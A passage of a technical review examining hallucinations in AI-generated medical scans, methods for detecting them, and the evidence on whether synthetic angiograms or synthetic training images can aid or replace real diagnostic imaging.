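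Latent diffusion adds another risk, because compressing a scan can discard the detail that shows disease. *Lesion-Aware Post-Training of Latent Diffusion Models for Synthesizing Diffusion MRI* (2025) addresses this for stroke. The system turns CT perfusion scans, which track blood flow in the brain, into diffusion MRI, which measures the movement of water and is unrelated to diffusion models. Using data from 817 patients, the researchers added training objectives that compare lesions in the full image instead of the compressed code, and the generated lesions became more accurate.

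Sharper images are not necessarily safer. When Xia and colleagues compared a diffusion model with a conventional network for cleaning up noisy PET scans, the diffusion model produced clearer anatomy but also more false content. They show only a few examples, so the result may not hold for diffusion models generally.

### What counts as a hallucination?

Researchers define hallucinations differently, which affects how many they count. Xia and colleagues' DREAM report on nuclear medicine narrowly defines them as realistic abnormalities or artefacts that are false when compared with a reference scan. It excludes uniform shifts in brightness and lesions that the software removes, classing the removed lesions as general errors.

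Granstedt and colleagues define a hallucination as any plausible error. They call a hallucination impactful if it harms the device's performance at its task, and benign if it has no significant effect. Streaks that a radiologist recognises as a scanner fault are errors but not hallucinations, even if they spoil much of the image. The same mistake can be a hallucination to a patient and an obvious error to a doctor. A benign hallucination can also become impactful if someone later uses the image for another purpose.

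CycleGAN added tumours to healthy brains and convincingly erased real ones. The FDA group's definition counts both as hallucinations, while the DREAM definition counts only the added tumours. Xia and colleagues chose the narrower definition because, in their experience, the typical problem in nuclear medicine is a small false lesion. But their examples include blood-flow scans labelled "false negative perfusion", which suggests that the software hid a real defect. The broader definition is more useful to patients because a missed tumour can harm them as easily as a false one.

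The FDA group emphasizes that these errors look plausible, which makes them harder for doctors to catch than an older method's obvious mistakes. Software that makes fewer serious errors than the older method could therefore still lead to worse care.

When a synthetic image depicts no real patient, there is no scan to compare it with. Granstedt and colleagues count such an image as a hallucination if it breaks the anatomical rules of its training data. They cite, for example, a synthetic photograph of the retina with more than one optic disc.

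### Comparing images patch by patch

When a real scan exists, software can search for hallucinations by comparing the generated image with it. Kc, Zeng and colleagues developed one such method, sFRC, at the FDA (*sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration*, 2026). It compares the images one small square at a time, so the rest of the image cannot hide a small false structure, as it can with PSNR.

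It also separates each square into spatial frequencies. Low frequencies carry broad shading, on which the two images nearly always agree. The highest carry fine edges and noise, on which they nearly always differ. Kc and colleagues found that hallucinations showed up mainly in between. For each ring $k$ of similar frequencies, the program calculates a correlation:

$$\text{FRC}(k)=\frac{\sum_{q\in k}\hat f_1(q)\,\hat f_2^{*}(q)}{\sqrt{\sum_{q\in k}|\hat f_1(q)|^2\ \sum_{q\in k}|\hat f_2(q)|^2}}$$

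Here $\hat f_1$ and $\hat f_2$ are the Fourier transforms of the two squares, which describe each square as a sum of wave patterns $q$, and the star marks the complex conjugate. The correlation is 1 if the patterns match in position and relative strength, and near 0 if they are unrelated. The program finds the frequency at which the correlation first drops below a set level, 0.5 for CT. If that frequency is too low, the program flags the square.

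To decide what "too early" means, the researchers marked known hallucinations in five CT images after consulting a medical officer. They set the limit at 0.33 cycles per millimetre, or detail that repeats about every 3 mm. The five images came from the same patient as the test images, so the limit may suit that patient better than others.

In the CT test, two GANs restored images that the researchers had shrunk by a factor of four. Both GANs were trained on smooth images from six patients. The results below are for sharper images, a type not used in training. The MRI test used four children's brain scans and a U-Net network trained on adults' scans.

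| Test and method | PSNR | Squares flagged |
|---|---|---|
| CT, simple enlargement without AI | 32.9 dB | 39.0% |
| CT, standard GAN | 33.7 dB | 6.5% |
| CT, newer GAN | 36.1 dB | 7.5% |
| MRI, full data, conventional method | 30.5 dB | 1.0% |
| MRI, a third of the data, conventional method | 27.7 dB | 30.6% |
| MRI, a third of the data, U-Net | 28.2 dB | 21.9% |

The newer GAN had the better PSNR but slightly more flagged squares, though Kc and colleagues acknowledge that the extra ones could be false alarms. On smooth images like those in the training set, the share of flagged squares fell to 3.7% for the standard GAN and 4.2% for the newer one, which is consistent with unfamiliar scans causing more hallucinations.

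Some of the errors could be serious. The standard GAN turned one continuous loop of bowel into two and made a patch of fat look like air. Radiologists look for even small amounts of air where there should be none, so this error could mislead them. In the MRI images, U-Net thickened grey matter and removed a fold of the brain's surface.

But a flagged square is not always a hallucination as the FDA group defines it. Simple enlargement invents no anatomy, yet it had the most flagged squares because it blurs. The method detects differences from the reference, but does not measure whether a doctor would be fooled. It also missed some hallucinations, although it often caught the same ones in neighbouring slices. The percentages are therefore useful for comparing similar programs, but they do not measure how often dangerous errors occur.

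Another measure, the hallucination index, compares the overall distribution of brightness values in the generated image and the reference. Xia and colleagues found that the PET program with fewer false features scored lower on this index. In Kc and colleagues' MRI test, U-Net's images scored better on a distance measure of the same kind than images made from the full data, which was clearly wrong. Xia and colleagues suggest calculating the index over smaller areas, which might help.

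Applying sFRC to synthetic angiograms would require aligning the two images very precisely. A shift of three pixels brings the correlation almost to zero for details that repeat every eight pixels and run in all directions, even if the images are otherwise identical. Kc and colleagues also rule out using sFRC for virtual staining when there is no real stain to compare with.

### When the patient has no real scan

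A method that compares generated images with real scans can test a generator before a hospital buys it, but it can't check a new patient's image if the real scan was never taken. Software that reconstructs an image from scanner data can at least check the result against that data. *Principled Confidence Estimation for Deep Computed Tomography* (2026) calculates which CT images are statistically compatible with the patient's X-ray measurements and flags any image from a diffusion model that falls outside that set.

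This check cannot catch a false detail that fits the measurements. *HalluGen* (2025) describes a way to make such details on purpose to evaluate restoration software. It steers a diffusion model away from the true image while keeping the output consistent with the measurement, and the results still look realistic.

Iagaru and colleagues describe a way to test whether a fast MRI scan could have missed a specific lesion, such as a cyst. The radiologist takes a cyst from another patient's scan, and software pastes only the part that the fast scan would not register into the new image. If the result still looks like a real cyst, the scan could have missed one. If the cyst is badly distorted, a real one would have changed the scan data.

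This method was tested on brain scans made with about an eighth of the usual data. A pineal gland cyst still looked realistic after being pasted in, and the reconstructed image showed no trace of it. A larger mass changed so much that the scan would have registered part of it. The method requires an exact linear formula linking the image to the measurement, and no such formula links a leaking vessel to a colour photograph.

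Another of their methods, which could in principle work without one, searches an archive for patients whose measurements match but whose true images differ. For angiography, that would mean finding nearly identical photographs with different angiograms. But good matches are rare, and the search failed on a collection of more than 16,500 brain slices. It worked on satellite images after the team cut them into small patches, which might also help with retinal images.

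A simpler option is to generate several images for the same patient and compare them. If a leak appears in three out of ten, the doctor knows that the images are not reliable evidence of one. This doesn't work with a GAN that ignores its random input, because it produces the same image every time. Even a diffusion model can repeat a mistake across images, and if its training archive had too many sick patients, the leak will appear too often.

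Developers can calibrate such uncertainty estimates on patients who have real scans. In *CHEM*, Li, Rosellon-Inclan and colleagues (2025) use conformal prediction to put a range around each feature of an image, wide enough to contain the true value in, say, 90% of cases. A doctor could use wide ranges to see which areas to distrust. The 90% rate is guaranteed only on average over many patients, and only if new patients resemble the calibration group, so it could fail for a rare disease. The team tested the method on images of galaxies and everyday photographs, not on medical scans.

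Some filters check the generator itself for signs of instability. *Local Intrinsic Dimension Unveils Hallucinations in Diffusion Models* (Sobieski, Tivnan and colleagues, 2026) estimated how many independent ways each generated image could vary. In a test on 128 synthetic hands, those with deformed, missing or extra fingers tended to have more ways to vary. A filter like this might catch a retina with two optic discs, but it is less likely to catch a false microaneurysm, since many real retinas have microaneurysms.

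The surest check is still to take the real scan. If a synthetic angiogram shows a leak that would change a patient's treatment, the doctor can check for it with a dye test first. A leak the generator left out is more dangerous, because nothing in the image gives the doctor a reason to order the test.

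## Can a synthetic scan replace the real one in diagnosis?

Doctors order an angiogram to learn something that the photograph doesn't show. A synthetic angiogram starts from that same photograph, which limits what it can add. Let $Y$ be the patient's true state (for example, whether a vessel leaks), $X$ the photograph, and $S$ the synthetic angiogram. Information theory measures how much $X$ reveals about $Y$ by their mutual information:

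$$I(Y;X)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid X)$$

$H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the patient's state, in bits, before anyone looks at the photograph. $H(Y\mid X)$ is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. The limit, known as the data processing inequality, is

$$I(Y;S)\le I(Y;X)$$

The proof is short. The information that the two images hold together splits in two ways:

$$I(Y;X,S)=I(Y;X)+I(Y;S\mid X)=I(Y;S)+I(Y;X\mid S)$$

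The photograph is the generator's only input from this patient, so $S$ contains no information about the patient beyond what $X$ contains, and $I(Y;S\mid X)$ is zero. The last term, $I(Y;X\mid S)$, cannot be negative, so $I(Y;S)$ cannot exceed $I(Y;X)$.

The same equation shows that a synthetic angiogram adds no information about the patient to the photograph it was made from. Most studies that report a benefit gave their software both images, so the benefit there cannot have come from new information.

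Adding randomness does not get around the limit. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) argues, for training data, that random numbers inside a system add no information unless they are correlated with the thing of interest. The noise in a diffusion model is unrelated to the patient, so it adds no information about them.

### When the photograph leaves the question open

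Suppose 1,000 eyes look the same in photographs, but 300 of them leak dye. The uncertainty about whether each eye leaks is 0.88 bits. A perfect dye test would remove all of that uncertainty by showing which eyes leak.

Suppose 1,000 eyes look the same in a photograph, but 300 of them have a leak that a real angiogram would show. A generator that always draws the same angiogram for the same photograph must either miss all 300 leaks or add false leaks to the other 700 eyes. A diffusion model that has learned the right proportion would draw leaks in about 300 eyes, but it would place them at random, so only about 90 of those eyes would really leak. An eye's chance of a leak therefore stays at 30% whether or not its synthetic angiogram shows one.

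The useful output here would be 30%, because a doctor who saw that figure might order the dye test. A sharp, bright patch on a realistic angiogram looks almost certain, and a doctor who believed it would be wrong 70% of the time.

The limit matters much less when the input nearly determines what the synthetic scan should show. An MRI scan leaves little doubt about how strongly soft tissue absorbs radiation, which is partly why synthetic CT works for calculating dose.

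### Why a synthetic scan can still help

The inequality describes what an ideal reader could learn, and no doctor or program extracts everything an image contains. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, proposed a measure that takes the reader's limits into account:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(X\to Y)=H_{\mathcal V}(Y)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X),\qquad H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[x](y)\big]$$

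$\mathcal V$ is the set of prediction rules available to the reader. Each rule $f$ uses an image $x$ to assign a probability to the true answer $y$, and the penalty is larger when that probability is lower. $H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)$ is the lowest average penalty that the available rules can approach, and $H_{\mathcal V}(Y)$ is the same quantity without an image. If $\mathcal V$ contains every possible rule, the measure becomes ordinary mutual information.

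Processing can increase the information that a limited reader can use. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which contains the sender's plans but is useless to someone who cannot decode it. Decryption makes the plans readable without adding anything to the message. *Data Checklist* (2024) reconciles the two views by explaining that a transformation only makes existing information more usable and creates no new information.

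A generator can also pass on what it learned from other patients' angiograms. If a certain appearance means a 30% chance of a leak, a grading program that has seen too few eyes to learn this may make a better guess with the generator's image. Neither program, however, has measured anything new about the patient.

If this account is right, synthetic images should help weak readers most and strong readers hardly at all. Sengupta, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested that prediction on microscope images of cancer cells in *On the Utility of Virtual Staining for Downstream Applications*. They trained five networks of increasing size to outline cell nuclei, using in turn unstained images, real fluorescent stains of the same cells, and virtual stains that two generators made from the unstained images.

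The virtual stain helped the smaller networks, but the largest network did about as well with the unstained images. When Sengupta and colleagues trained that large network on sets of 100 to 15,000 images, the virtual stain helped only when the set was small. Their comparisons also included telling drug-treated cells from untreated ones, and in some of the comparisons the virtual stain made a strong network worse.

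The real stain gave better outlines than the virtual one. The comparison was biased towards the real stain, because software had used it to draw the outlines that counted as correct. But the virtual stain also produced visible errors, such as merging two neighbouring cells.

An earlier experiment on simulated images had a similar result. In *Impact of deep learning-based image super-resolution on binary signal detection*, Zhang, Kelkar and colleagues (2021) used neural networks to sharpen blurred images with textures like those of a mammogram. The tasks included telling two neighbouring points from a short line and detecting a cluster of tiny calcium deposits. Sharpening improved the usual image-quality scores, but in many of the tests it improved detection little or not at all, and sometimes made it worse. It could help the weaker detection methods under certain conditions.

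A synthetic angiogram might help a doctor notice something they missed in the photograph it was generated from. But the doctor may also mistake it for independent evidence that confirms what the photograph shows.

### A test with synthetic OCT angiography

The most direct evidence on replacement comes from OCT angiography, which maps blood flow without dye. Fewer clinics have the equipment for it than for ordinary OCT, so several groups have trained generators to produce the map from an ordinary OCT scan. They report image-similarity scores above 31 dB for PSNR and above 0.9 for SSIM. *In Defense of OCTA* (Chertok, Tiosano and colleagues, 2026) examines whether doctors can still take the measurements they order the scan for from these synthetic maps.

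They took a network trained to outline vessels on real OCT angiography, froze it so that it could not adapt to synthetic images, and ran it on the real and the synthetic scan of each eye. They measured the loss from using a synthetic scan as the drop in Dice score from the real scan to the synthetic one. The 50 test eyes came from a public collection and were not used to train the outlining network or the generators.

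Chertok and colleagues tested two generators, XOCT and TransPro. They used the published version of XOCT and trained TransPro themselves until its image scores came close to XOCT's, so poor training is unlikely to explain the losses below.

| Structure | Dice, real scan | Dice, XOCT | Dice, TransPro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large vessels | 0.862 | 0.831 | 0.761 |
| Capillary-free zone at the centre of the retina | 0.764 | 0.678 | 0.609 |
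| Capillaries | 0.798 | 0.635 | 0.591 |

With XOCT, the loss for capillaries was about five times the loss for large vessels. The 95% interval for the capillary loss is 0.156 to 0.170, so the loss is unlikely to be due to a chance selection of test eyes. Missing capillaries are an important sign of poor blood supply in diabetic eyes, so the synthetic scan is least reliable for something doctors particularly want to see.

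Some coarser measurements were close to those from real scans. The area of the capillary-free zone was 0.333 mm² on XOCT's scans and 0.329 mm² on the real ones, although the lower Dice score shows that the zone's outline had shifted. TransPro made the zone about 30% too large.

### Blurred, unfamiliar or invented?

Blur in a synthetic scan would also produce poor capillary outlines, so Chertok and colleagues compared how much fine detail the real and synthetic scans contained, regardless of where it appeared. The synthetic scans were as sharp as real ones blurred by a filter 0.4 pixels wide, which is almost no blur. Real scans with that much blur still scored 0.798 for capillaries. Real scans scored as badly as XOCT's only when the filter was about 1.0 pixel wide, and as badly as TransPro's at 1.2 pixels. The synthetic scans contained plenty of fine texture, but much of it did not match the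 patient's capillaries.

Another possibility is that the outlining network was unused to synthetic scans. Chertok and colleagues retrained its final part, the decoder, on synthetic scans labelled with the true vessels. The capillary score fell slightly, to 0.617. They conclude that the synthetic scans lack the information.

The retraining result is weaker evidence than the blur test. Training on synthetic scans should not lower a network's score on them, so the lower score may mean that the retraining went poorly. The retraining also changed only part of the network. However, a different outlining network, built from scratch, showed a similar drop on the synthetic scans (from 0.796 to 0.620), so the main finding does not depend on one network.

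Dice also penalizes small shifts more heavily in thin structures. If a generator draws a vessel one pixel to the side, the score is 0.90 for a vessel ten pixels wide but only 0.67 for one three pixels wide. Some of the loss in the capillary score could therefore come from small displacements, which matter less to a doctor judging capillary density. Chertok and colleagues acknowledge that Dice is only a stand-in for a clinical reading, and that the capillary result comes from one type of scanner.

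The researchers did not run an outlining network directly on the ordinary OCT scans. That test would help to show whether the scans lack the positions of the capillaries or the generators lost them. A better generator could recover the positions only if the scans contain them.

### The missed new vessels

Chertok and colleagues also looked at macular neovascularisation, the growth of abnormal vessels into or under the central retina, which defines the "wet" form of age-related macular degeneration. They retrained both generators on 478 pairs of scans from another make of scanner and examined three eyes left out of the training. The real scans of all three showed a branching network of new vessels in a layer that normally has none, but neither generator reproduced it.

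The researchers then used software to look for abnormal vessels on the synthetic scans and compared their location with the real ones. The overlap was between 0 and 0.18 of the total area that the two covered. Both generators still drew the large normal vessels, but they seem to have drawn what that layer usually looks like instead of what it looked like in these patients.

A doctor who used the synthetic scan to look for new vessels would have found a normal-looking layer in each of these three eyes. Three eyes are far too few to estimate how often this happens, and Chertok and colleagues present them only as examples. The scanner also poorly shows the space beneath the retina's pigment layer, where one common type of new vessel grows. Missing the vessels would not always change the treatment, because doctors usually decide to treat when they see fluid on ordinary OCT.

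### Adding OCT to the photograph

The best result for synthetic angiograms comes from the OCT-guided model by Ma and colleagues, which uses an OCT scan as well as a photograph. The scan can show swelling and other changes beneath the surface that often accompany leakage, so the model has a better basis for drawing a leak than it would with the photograph alone.

Ma and colleagues trained software to classify diabetic retinopathy, retinitis and disorders of the choroid. They measured its performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of its positive calls that are right with the share of true cases that it finds. Here 100 is perfect:

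| What the software received | F1 |
|---|---|
| Photograph and OCT | 43.16 |
| The same, plus an angiogram from one of five earlier GANs | 45.84 to 47.97 |
| The same, plus an angiogram from the OCT-guided model | 51.49 |
| The same, plus the real angiogram | 53.80 |

The OCT-guided angiogram provided 78% of the improvement that the real one did. Angiograms from the earlier GANs, which used only the photograph, provided between 25% and 45%.

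The table has no confidence intervals. If the classifier was tested on a quarter of all 3,676 eyes, or 919 eyes, a score near 50% would have a standard error of about 1.6 points. The 2.3-point gap between the synthetic and the real angiogram could then easily be chance. The 8.3-point gain over using no angiogram is harder to attribute to chance, though results also vary between training runs.

The comparison may overstate how well the synthetic angiogram performs. Ma and colleagues used 60% of their data to train the generator and 75% of the disease cases to train the classifier, but they don't explain how the two splits overlap. The generator may therefore have been trained on real angiograms of some of the eyes used to test the classifier.

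Clinicians had also picked the OCT slices, about three per eye, because they were informative for diagnosis. The generator receives the position of each slice, which hints at where the disease is because a doctor chose to look there. The classifier without an angiogram also had the slices, so it shared at least some of this advantage. The advantage would be missing in a screening programme, where no clinician would have picked the slices.

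Because of the information limit, a better classifier should be able to gain the same 8.3 points directly from the photograph and the OCT scan. The classifier in this test was a fairly small network that reached only 53.8 even with the real angiogram. An ophthalmologist would probably get much more from a real angiogram than this network did, which could widen the gap between real and synthetic angiograms.

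Ma and colleagues also show that the model blurred vessel edges and had trouble with very small or widely scattered leaks.

### Closed capillaries in 319 patients

Masayoshi and colleagues had 403 pairs of photographs and angiograms from 319 patients with a blocked branch of the retinal vein. They trained software to outline the areas where capillaries had closed. One version used the real angiogram, another used the photograph, and a third used the photograph and a synthetic angiogram.

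The version with the real angiogram had a median Dice score of 82.0%. The other two scored slightly lower, with the photograph alone probably lowest, but none of the differences was statistically significant. With only 35 test images, the lack of a significant difference does not show that the three are equally good.

The medians also don't show the worst cases. With the real angiogram, all but two images scored above 60%, and the software always found more than half of the closed area. The other two versions had lower minimum scores. Masayoshi and colleagues suggest that the photograph works well when it contains a visible sign, such as a haemorrhage, and fails when the damage shows only with dye. They had preferred photographs in which blood did not block the view, so ordinary clinic photographs might give worse results.

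Adding the synthetic angiogram raised the score for some eyes and lowered it for others. Its clearest effect was to reduce the uncertainty of the software's predictions. Masayoshi and colleagues ran each prediction 100 times with random parts of the network switched off, and the answers varied significantly more with the photograph alone than with either kind of angiogram.

Masayoshi and colleagues consider the software's greater confidence useful because the synthetic angiogram evened out shadows and so produced fewer false warnings in healthy areas. That is plausible, but a warning system also has to show uncertainty where the software has missed something. They measured uncertainty across the whole image and in healthy areas, but not separately in the closed areas that the software missed. Their generator sometimes hid haemorrhages, and greater confidence could be harmful in those eyes.

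### Ultrawide photographs and a second dye

Other studies compared the synthetic angiogram only with the photograph. In *UWF-RI2FA*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) used ultrawide-field images, which cover 200 degrees of the retina instead of the usual 55 or less. They trained pix2pixHD on 18,321 pairs from 1,263 patients to produce early, middle and late angiograms. They tested whether the synthetic angiograms helped software grade diabetic retinopathy in a public collection of about 250 photographs.

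The AUROC was 0.869 with the photograph alone, 0.886 with the early synthetic angiogram added, 0.887 with the early and middle ones, and 0.904 with all three. Chen and colleagues report a P value below 0.001 for the last result, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce a difference this large.

The test set was only a fifth of the collection, or about 50 photographs. An AUROC near 0.87 from 50 patients, half of them sick, would have a standard error of about 0.05, which is larger than the improvement. A paired comparison can detect smaller differences, but the P value is still surprisingly low for so few images, and the result needs to be confirmed on a larger test set.

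The grading software was trained on only about 150 photographs, while the generator was trained on thousands of pairs. Sengupta and colleagues found that synthetic images help most in this situation, so the advantage might shrink if the grader had more training data. Chen and colleagues also note that distortion made lesions harder to generate at the edges of the images, which are the main reason for taking an ultrawide photograph.

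Several of the same researchers had already made synthetic images for a different dye test, indocyanine green angiography. This dye shows the choroid beneath the retina better than fluorescein does, and doctors use it to examine age-related macular degeneration (AMD). The team trained the generator on 99,002 pairs of photographs and angiography frames. These pairs included only 3,195 different photographs, from 1,172 patients, because the team paired each photograph with many frames from the same visit.

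They tested the images on a separate collection of 13,887 photographs and held back a fifth of them for the final test. The software sorted eyes into no AMD, early or intermediate AMD, and two late forms. Adding synthetic angiograms from all three phases raised the AUROC from 0.93 to 0.97. Adding only the early-phase image made no significant difference.

This is much stronger evidence than the ultrawide result because the test set is more than 50 times larger. The photograph-only software had misclassified 49 eyes with late wet AMD, and adding synthetic angiograms corrected 21 or 22 of them. The synthetic angiograms were less reliable for patients from another hospital, where two ophthalmologists' ratings put 12% in the poor range, compared with 5.3% at the original hospital. Thick bleeding or scars could also make the generator miss lesions or show ones that weren't there.

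Shi and colleagues likewise found an improvement in grading diabetic retinopathy when they used large collections of photographs, so a shortage of training data can't fully explain such gains.

### Which comparison did each study make?

The studies answer different questions, depending on what they compared with the synthetic image:

| Study and task | Without the synthetic image | With it | With the real test |
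|---|---|---|---|
| Chertok and colleagues, outlining capillaries (Dice, XOCT) | not tested | 0.635 | 0.798 |
| Ma and colleagues, three diseases (F1) | 43.16 | 51.49 | 53.80 |
| Masayoshi and colleagues, closed capillaries (median Dice) | not significantly lower than the real test | not significantly lower than the real test | 82.0% |
| Chen and colleagues, diabetic retinopathy (AUROC) | 0.869 | 0.904 | not tested |
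| Indocyanine green, AMD (AUROC) | 0.93 | 0.97 | not tested |

A comparison with the photograph alone can support using synthetic angiograms to aid screening software, but not using them to replace the dye test, because nobody measured how much better the software would have done with a real angiogram. Chen and colleagues cite earlier studies in which real ultrawide angiography allowed more accurate grading of diabetic retinopathy than photographs did.

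The labels in the screening studies are also a problem, because the grades in public collections generally come from people who looked at the photographs. Software can therefore score perfectly without detecting anything that only dye would show. An improvement on such a test shows only that the synthetic angiogram made the photograph easier to read. The study of closed capillaries has better labels, because its ophthalmologists marked the correct areas while looking at the real angiograms.

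The eye's later condition would be an even better standard for judging a synthetic angiogram. Silva, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Diabetic Retinopathy Severity on Ultra-Widefield Fluorescein Angiography versus Color Photography*, set out to compare how well real angiograms and colour photographs indicate the risk that the disease will get worse. Adding a synthetic angiogram to such a comparison would show whether it recovers any of the information the dye provides.

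A trial to test whether synthetic scans can replace real ones would also need far more patients than most of these tests had. If a synthetic angiogram found every leak in 60 eyes known to leak, its true miss rate could still be as high as 5%, at 95% confidence. If 30% of patients had a leak, the trial would need about 200 people to include those 60 eyes, and all of them would also need the real dye test.

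## Do diagnostic models improve when synthetic images are added to their training data?

Most studies that add synthetic images to a real training set report modest improvements in diagnostic models. Models trained only on synthetic images usually perform worse than those trained on real ones. The published gains are probably too high on average, and they depend heavily on which images developers add and what they compare the result with.

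### How a generator can add to the data it learned from

A generator that learned only from a set of X-rays can't add information about disease to that set, because the same limit applies as with synthetic angiograms. But its images can still help a diagnostic model use the information already there.

Synthetic images can help by adding examples of rare diseases to the training data. *Evaluating Synthetic Skin Lesion Images for Classifier Training* (Kumarasinghe, Bui and Ghanbarzadeh, 2026) used a training set with 5,364 images of ordinary moles and only 92 of dermatofibroma, a harmless skin lump. A classifier could miss every dermatofibroma and still be right nearly all the time. Repeating the same 92 photographs during training corrects the balance, but the classifier may just memorise them. A generator can supply images of dermatofibromas with different lighting, position and skin.

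Synthetic images can also vary features unrelated to the disease. *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts* (Ktena, Wiles and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a training set in which most melanomas are on light skin. A model could learn to predict skin tone instead of melanoma. Synthetic melanomas on dark skin would break that link, provided the generator has learned what such melanomas look like.

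Synthetic images can give a diagnostic model information that its own training data lacks if the generator has also learned from other images. Many generators start from a model trained on huge numbers of everyday pictures, and some also learn from scans that no doctor has labelled. A developer might also have supplied this information directly by pretraining the diagnostic model on the same images.

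Results so far have been more modest than Osuala and colleagues' 2022 hypothesis that GANs could generate most of the variety that cancer-imaging models need.

### What 160 studies found

The broadest evidence is a systematic review, *Quality Assessment and Model Training Impact of Synthetic Images*, by Folguera-Profitós, Ramiro-Pareta and colleagues, published in *JMIR AI* in October 2026. The review included 160 peer-reviewed studies from January 2020 to September 2025. GANs made the images in 119 of them and diffusion models in 28. It excluded image translation, so it does not cover synthetic angiograms.

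| Training set, compared with real images alone | Score | Median change |
|---|---|---|
| Real and synthetic | Precision (share of positive calls that are right) | +7.8% |
| Real and synthetic | Recall (share of true cases found) | +5.3% |
| Real and synthetic | Accuracy | +4.3% |
| Real and synthetic | AUROC | +4.0% |
| Real and synthetic | Dice | +1.2% |
| Synthetic only | Dice | −10.2% |

These are relative changes, so a 4% gain would lift an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.832. Outlining an organ or tumour benefits least, perhaps because the outline has to match the image almost pixel by pixel. In *Cross Modality Medical Image Synthesis for Improving Liver Segmentation*, Rafiq, Ali and colleagues (2025) turned CT scans into extra MRI scans, which improved their liver outlines by a similarly small 1.17% on a measure closely related to Dice.

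The medians show the usual direction of the results, but a hospital can't use them to predict how its own project will turn out, because they combine different diseases, scanners, generators and ratios of synthetic to real images. Each comparison counts equally, however many patients it involved, and one study could contribute several comparisons. The reviewers could not calculate a proper pooled estimate because more than 80% of the studies gave incomplete figures for sample size and variation.

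Only 60 of the 160 studies were judged to have a low risk of bias, while 67 raised some concerns and 33 raised high concern. Some studies did not clearly separate the data used for generation from the data used for testing. If a generator is trained on data from the test patients, its images can include information about them that the diagnostic model then learns, making the test too easy.

Selective reporting alone could produce gains of this size. Suppose synthetic images make no difference, and each measured result varies by chance with a standard deviation of 4%. If every team tries four versions and publishes the best, the median published gain will be 4%. Trying many versions is common. Kumarasinghe and colleagues cite a 2018 skin-lesion study that tested eight mixtures of real and synthetic images, and only one improved the AUROC.

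The true average is therefore probably lower than the published one, by an unknown amount. The review also excluded preprints, where several of the null results described below appeared. But selective reporting can't explain the losses from synthetic-only training, because it would make those losses look smaller.

### Tests at unfamiliar hospitals

Diagnostic software often does worse at a hospital whose patients or equipment differ from those in its training data. Ktena and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, tested whether images from diffusion models could reduce this problem. They chose the share of synthetic images in each task by its results on a validation set:

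| Task | Real labelled images | Synthetic share in training | External test | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer in lymph-node tissue | 302,436 image patches | 50% | 85,054 patches from another hospital | accuracy +48.5% |
| Five conditions in chest X-rays | 201,055 X-rays | 100% | 17,723 X-rays from another collection | average AUROC +5.2% |
| 27 skin conditions | up to 16,530 cases from the US | 75% | 6,639 images from Australia | sensitivity to high-risk conditions +63.5% |

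The tissue result, one of the two largest, compares the model with one trained without any augmentation. Hospitals stain tissue differently, and simply varying the colours of the real patches solves much of the problem this causes. The best version with synthetic images was only 3.2% better than a model trained that way. The skin result, the other large figure, comes from a training set that the researchers had deliberately skewed, leaving at most 100 samples from one sex.

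The chest X-ray results differed by disease. The AUROC for detecting an enlarged heart rose by 21.1%. Detection of fluid around the lungs improved more at the new site than at the original one, while detection of partly collapsed lung hardly improved there. An average gain of 5.2% would therefore be a poor guide to the gain for a particular disease.

The best chest model was trained only on synthetic images, which is also surprising because synthetic-only training usually worsens performance. The size of the generator's own training set, about 200,000 real X-rays, probably helped.

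In all three tasks, the generator was trained on images that the diagnostic model could not use. These were 1.8 million unlabelled patches for tissue, images with uncertain labels for chest X-rays, and unlabelled photographs from the external sources for skin. The skin photographs included some from the Australian source, so the test on that source was not entirely new to the generator. Part of the benefit may therefore come from extra real data that reached the diagnostic model through the generator.

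### Half a million synthetic chest X-rays

The order in which a model receives real and synthetic images can matter as much as whether it receives them. Moroianu, Bluethgen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* with RoentGen-v2, which makes chest X-rays from written descriptions. The earlier RoentGen had learned from about 35,000 X-rays and their reports. For the new version, the team trained Stable Diffusion, a general image generator, on about 68,000 X-rays from a Boston hospital. The descriptions included the patient's age, sex and race as well as the radiologist's findings.

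The team generated 565,154 synthetic X-rays and had about 66,000 real ones for training. Some classifiers learned from both kinds mixed together. Others learned first from the synthetic images (pretraining) and then from the real ones (fine-tuning). The scores are average AUROCs over the findings in each test set:

| Test set | Real only | Mixed | Synthetic first, then real |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR (same hospital) | 0.772 | 0.770 | 0.798 |
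| CheXpert | 0.700 | 0.730 | 0.732 |
| NIH | 0.661 | 0.696 | 0.726 |
| PadChest | 0.721 | 0.753 | 0.781 |
| VinDr | 0.641 | 0.641 | 0.683 |

Adding synthetic images to the real ones made no significant difference at the original hospital or on VinDr, but it helped on the other three collections. The benefit levelled off at about 300,000 synthetic images, or five for every real one. Training on synthetic images alone scored 0.756 at the original hospital, significantly below training on real images alone. On PadChest it scored 0.753, which was as good as training on both.

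Pretraining did better than mixing on every test set, though the difference on CheXpert was not significant. With the full mixture, only about one training image in ten was real, so the classifier may have learned the peculiarities of synthetic X-rays. With pretraining, it is fine-tuned on real images alone. *Enhancing Fetal Plane Classification Accuracy with Data Augmentation Using Diffusion Models* (2025) found a similar difference with ultrasound scans of unborn babies. One network reached 89.6% accuracy after pretraining on 30,000 synthetic images and fine-tuning on 9,923 real ones, compared with 88.3% when the same images were mixed.

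Moroianu and colleagues also found that a classifier pretrained on synthetic images needed fewer than 10,000 real X-rays to match one trained on all 66,000. They conclude that synthetic images reduce the need for real data. But the generator had learned from the full real training set, so a hospital that had only 10,000 X-rays and built its own generator might do much worse. A hospital that downloads RoentGen-v2's images could benefit, because that generator has already been trained on another hospital's X-rays.

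None of the team's strategies included pretraining the classifier on real X-rays from a different hospital, which would show how much of the improvement requires a generator.

### Do synthetic images make diagnosis fairer?

Researchers usually measure fairness as the gap in a model's performance between the patient groups for which it works best and worst. In Ktena and colleagues' chest X-ray test, synthetic images cut the AUROC gap between men and women at the new site by 0.031, or 44.6%, which implies a fall from about 0.07 to about 0.04.

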